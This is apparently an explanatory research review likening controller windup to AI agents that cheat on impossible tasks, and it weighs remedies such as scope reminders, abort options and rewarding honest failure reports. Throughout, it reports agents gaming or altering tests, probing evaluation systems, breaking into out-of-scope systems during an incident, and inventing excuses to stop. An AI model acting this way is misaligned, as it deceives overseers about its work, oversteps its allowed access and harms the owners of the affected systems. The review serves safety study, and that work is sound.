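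Other results fit windup less well. A controller's stored total grows for as long as the error lasts, but task badness leveled off after about ten failures. No particular level triggered cheating either, since 73 percent of honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, another of the models, task badness was high in both honest failures and cheating runs, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

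Repeated failure also seems to have only a modest effect on cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average cheating rate rose from 33 to 38 percent. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if mounting frustration drove cheating. A third of Vaid's team agents cheated in the first round, before any of their submissions had been rejected.

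Whether agents escape control appears to depend much more on opportunity than on unmet demand. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models, separately varying the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints, and whether the agent had an opportunity to do something unsafe. On average, more pressure raised the rate of escaping control by 3.2 percentage points, weaker constraints raised it by 22.8, and an unsafe opportunity raised it by 32.2. The averages imply that the rate was close to zero without an opportunity, about 9 percent with an opportunity and intact constraints, and 55 percent with an opportunity and weakened constraints. Pressure had a larger effect in this last case, raising the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 percent. A controller with a saturated actuator has no such opportunity, because it has no other way to act on the system.

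Windup also differs from an agent's persistence in its cause, which is a known variable that an engineer can read and reset. An agent's persistence is largely learned, which is why two models can respond so differently to the same obstacle. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks after removing tools that every successful attempt had used. It notes that the usual tests reward persistence and final success, so they can overlook agents that keep working after success has become impossible. Training that rewards only success would encourage the same habit.

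Part of an agent's misbehavior does build up within a session, however, and a restart can clear it. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70 percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. A fresh agent given only the first agent's written notes cheated 39 percent of the time. Restarting therefore works somewhat like resetting a controller's stored total, but it can't remove the tendency behind the 32 percent rate.

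### Telling the agent that the limit binds

Back-calculation relies on a signal that shows how far the actuator fell short of the command. The nearest counterpart for an agent is a clear statement that a limit is real and that the agent must not work around it. Researchers have tested such statements many times, with mixed results.

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on their short problems, this time with contradictory tests. When the instructions only asked for a correct function and forbade changes to the tests, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, both cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The strictest instructions told the models to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to shape their code to pass it. Under those instructions, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 cheated 33 percent. On the larger software tasks, a similar change in instructions reduced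 GPT-5's cheating from 66 to 54 percent.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The harshest set, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The kind of cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the evaluation's own systems, so an instruction can lead some agents to change how they cheat rather than stop.

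The timing of a reminder also matters. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the agent's own recent activity outweighs an older instruction. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions addresses this weakness, and the company reports that its model stayed aligned through longer sessions, though it gives no figures.

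The limit also has to be stated unambiguously. In replays of an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model acted against a real company's system 69 percent of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to 23 percent, and in most of those cases the model only read from the system without changing anything. A direct prohibition in a user message cut the rate to zero.

Agents may discount a warning if they see that cheating works. In Vaid's teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one teammate had done so and nobody objected. Only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. But when the teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

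### Rewarding an honest report of failure

An agent is more likely to stop if stopping is one of its available actions. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human. On tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

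An agent's way of aborting a task has to work. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer finish, and tried to abort. An error in the harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it looked for other routes and broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. The break-ins would not have happened if the harness had accepted the first request.

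A developer can go further and reward the report of failure during training. Anthropic makes some ordinary tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards a model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The reward should depend on the obstacle being real. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct solution, and 1 point for reporting failure on a task that really is blocked. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its task is blocked, and an even chance of solving it otherwise, reporting is worth 0.4 points on average and continuing is worth 0.3, so it should report. If the chance of a real block is only 10 percent, reporting is worth 0.1 and continuing 0.45. A flat reward of 0.4 for any report would instead encourage the agent to abandon every task that it had less than a 40 percent chance of solving.

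Anthropic tested the broader alignment training that includes these tasks. It compared the released Claude Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same partly trained model but received more of this training. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the starting model averaged 5.2, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with more alignment training averaged 2.8. These results are encouraging, but the scale measures how a model reasons, not how often it stops, and the impossible tasks were only part of the extra training.

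The remedy could also make agents give up too easily. Anthropic left early versions of such training out of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. It now thinks they were not particularly responsible for the laziness and that leaving them out was a mistake. But giving up can itself be a fault, and in 18.6 percent of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, Mythos 5 made up an excuse to stop.

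To reward honest reports, someone must know which reports are honest. This is easy when the developer created the obstacle, but otherwise it depends on a verifier that can make mistakes. Agents' own accounts are unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations. When a user challenged the models about the rule-breaking, fewer than half of their answers called it wrong, according to CyberScoop.

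### Lowering the target

After the Gripen crash, Saab kept the controller from commanding more than the control surfaces could deliver. A designer could similarly ask an agent for less, for example by accepting a partial result or removing a deadline. The evidence on whether this helps is mostly indirect.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that could not reach a user's goal without breaking a firm rule. When instructions were urgent, the agents met repeated obstacles and gradually began to treat the rule as negotiable. Without the urgency, agents at the same dead end refused and gave an explanation. This finding comes from a close reading of transcripts. The 3.2-point effect of pressure in *The Missing Boundary* suggests that the average benefit of removing urgency may be small where constraints are sound.

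Changing the wording of the request may not be enough either. The loosest instructions in ImpossibleBench asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all tests. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the instructions dropped the demand to pass all tests. In Vaid's experiments, though, cheating was far rarer without the sentence saying that passing code is accepted. Perhaps cheating depends on what the agent expects to count as success. If so, a lower target will help only if the agent believes it will get credit for meeting it.

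A direct test could tell agents that they will get credit for whatever part of an impossible task they can do honestly, and compare the results with what happens when agents are given an option to abort instead. The test should also include solvable tasks, because an agent that gets credit for half the work may stop halfway when it could have finished.
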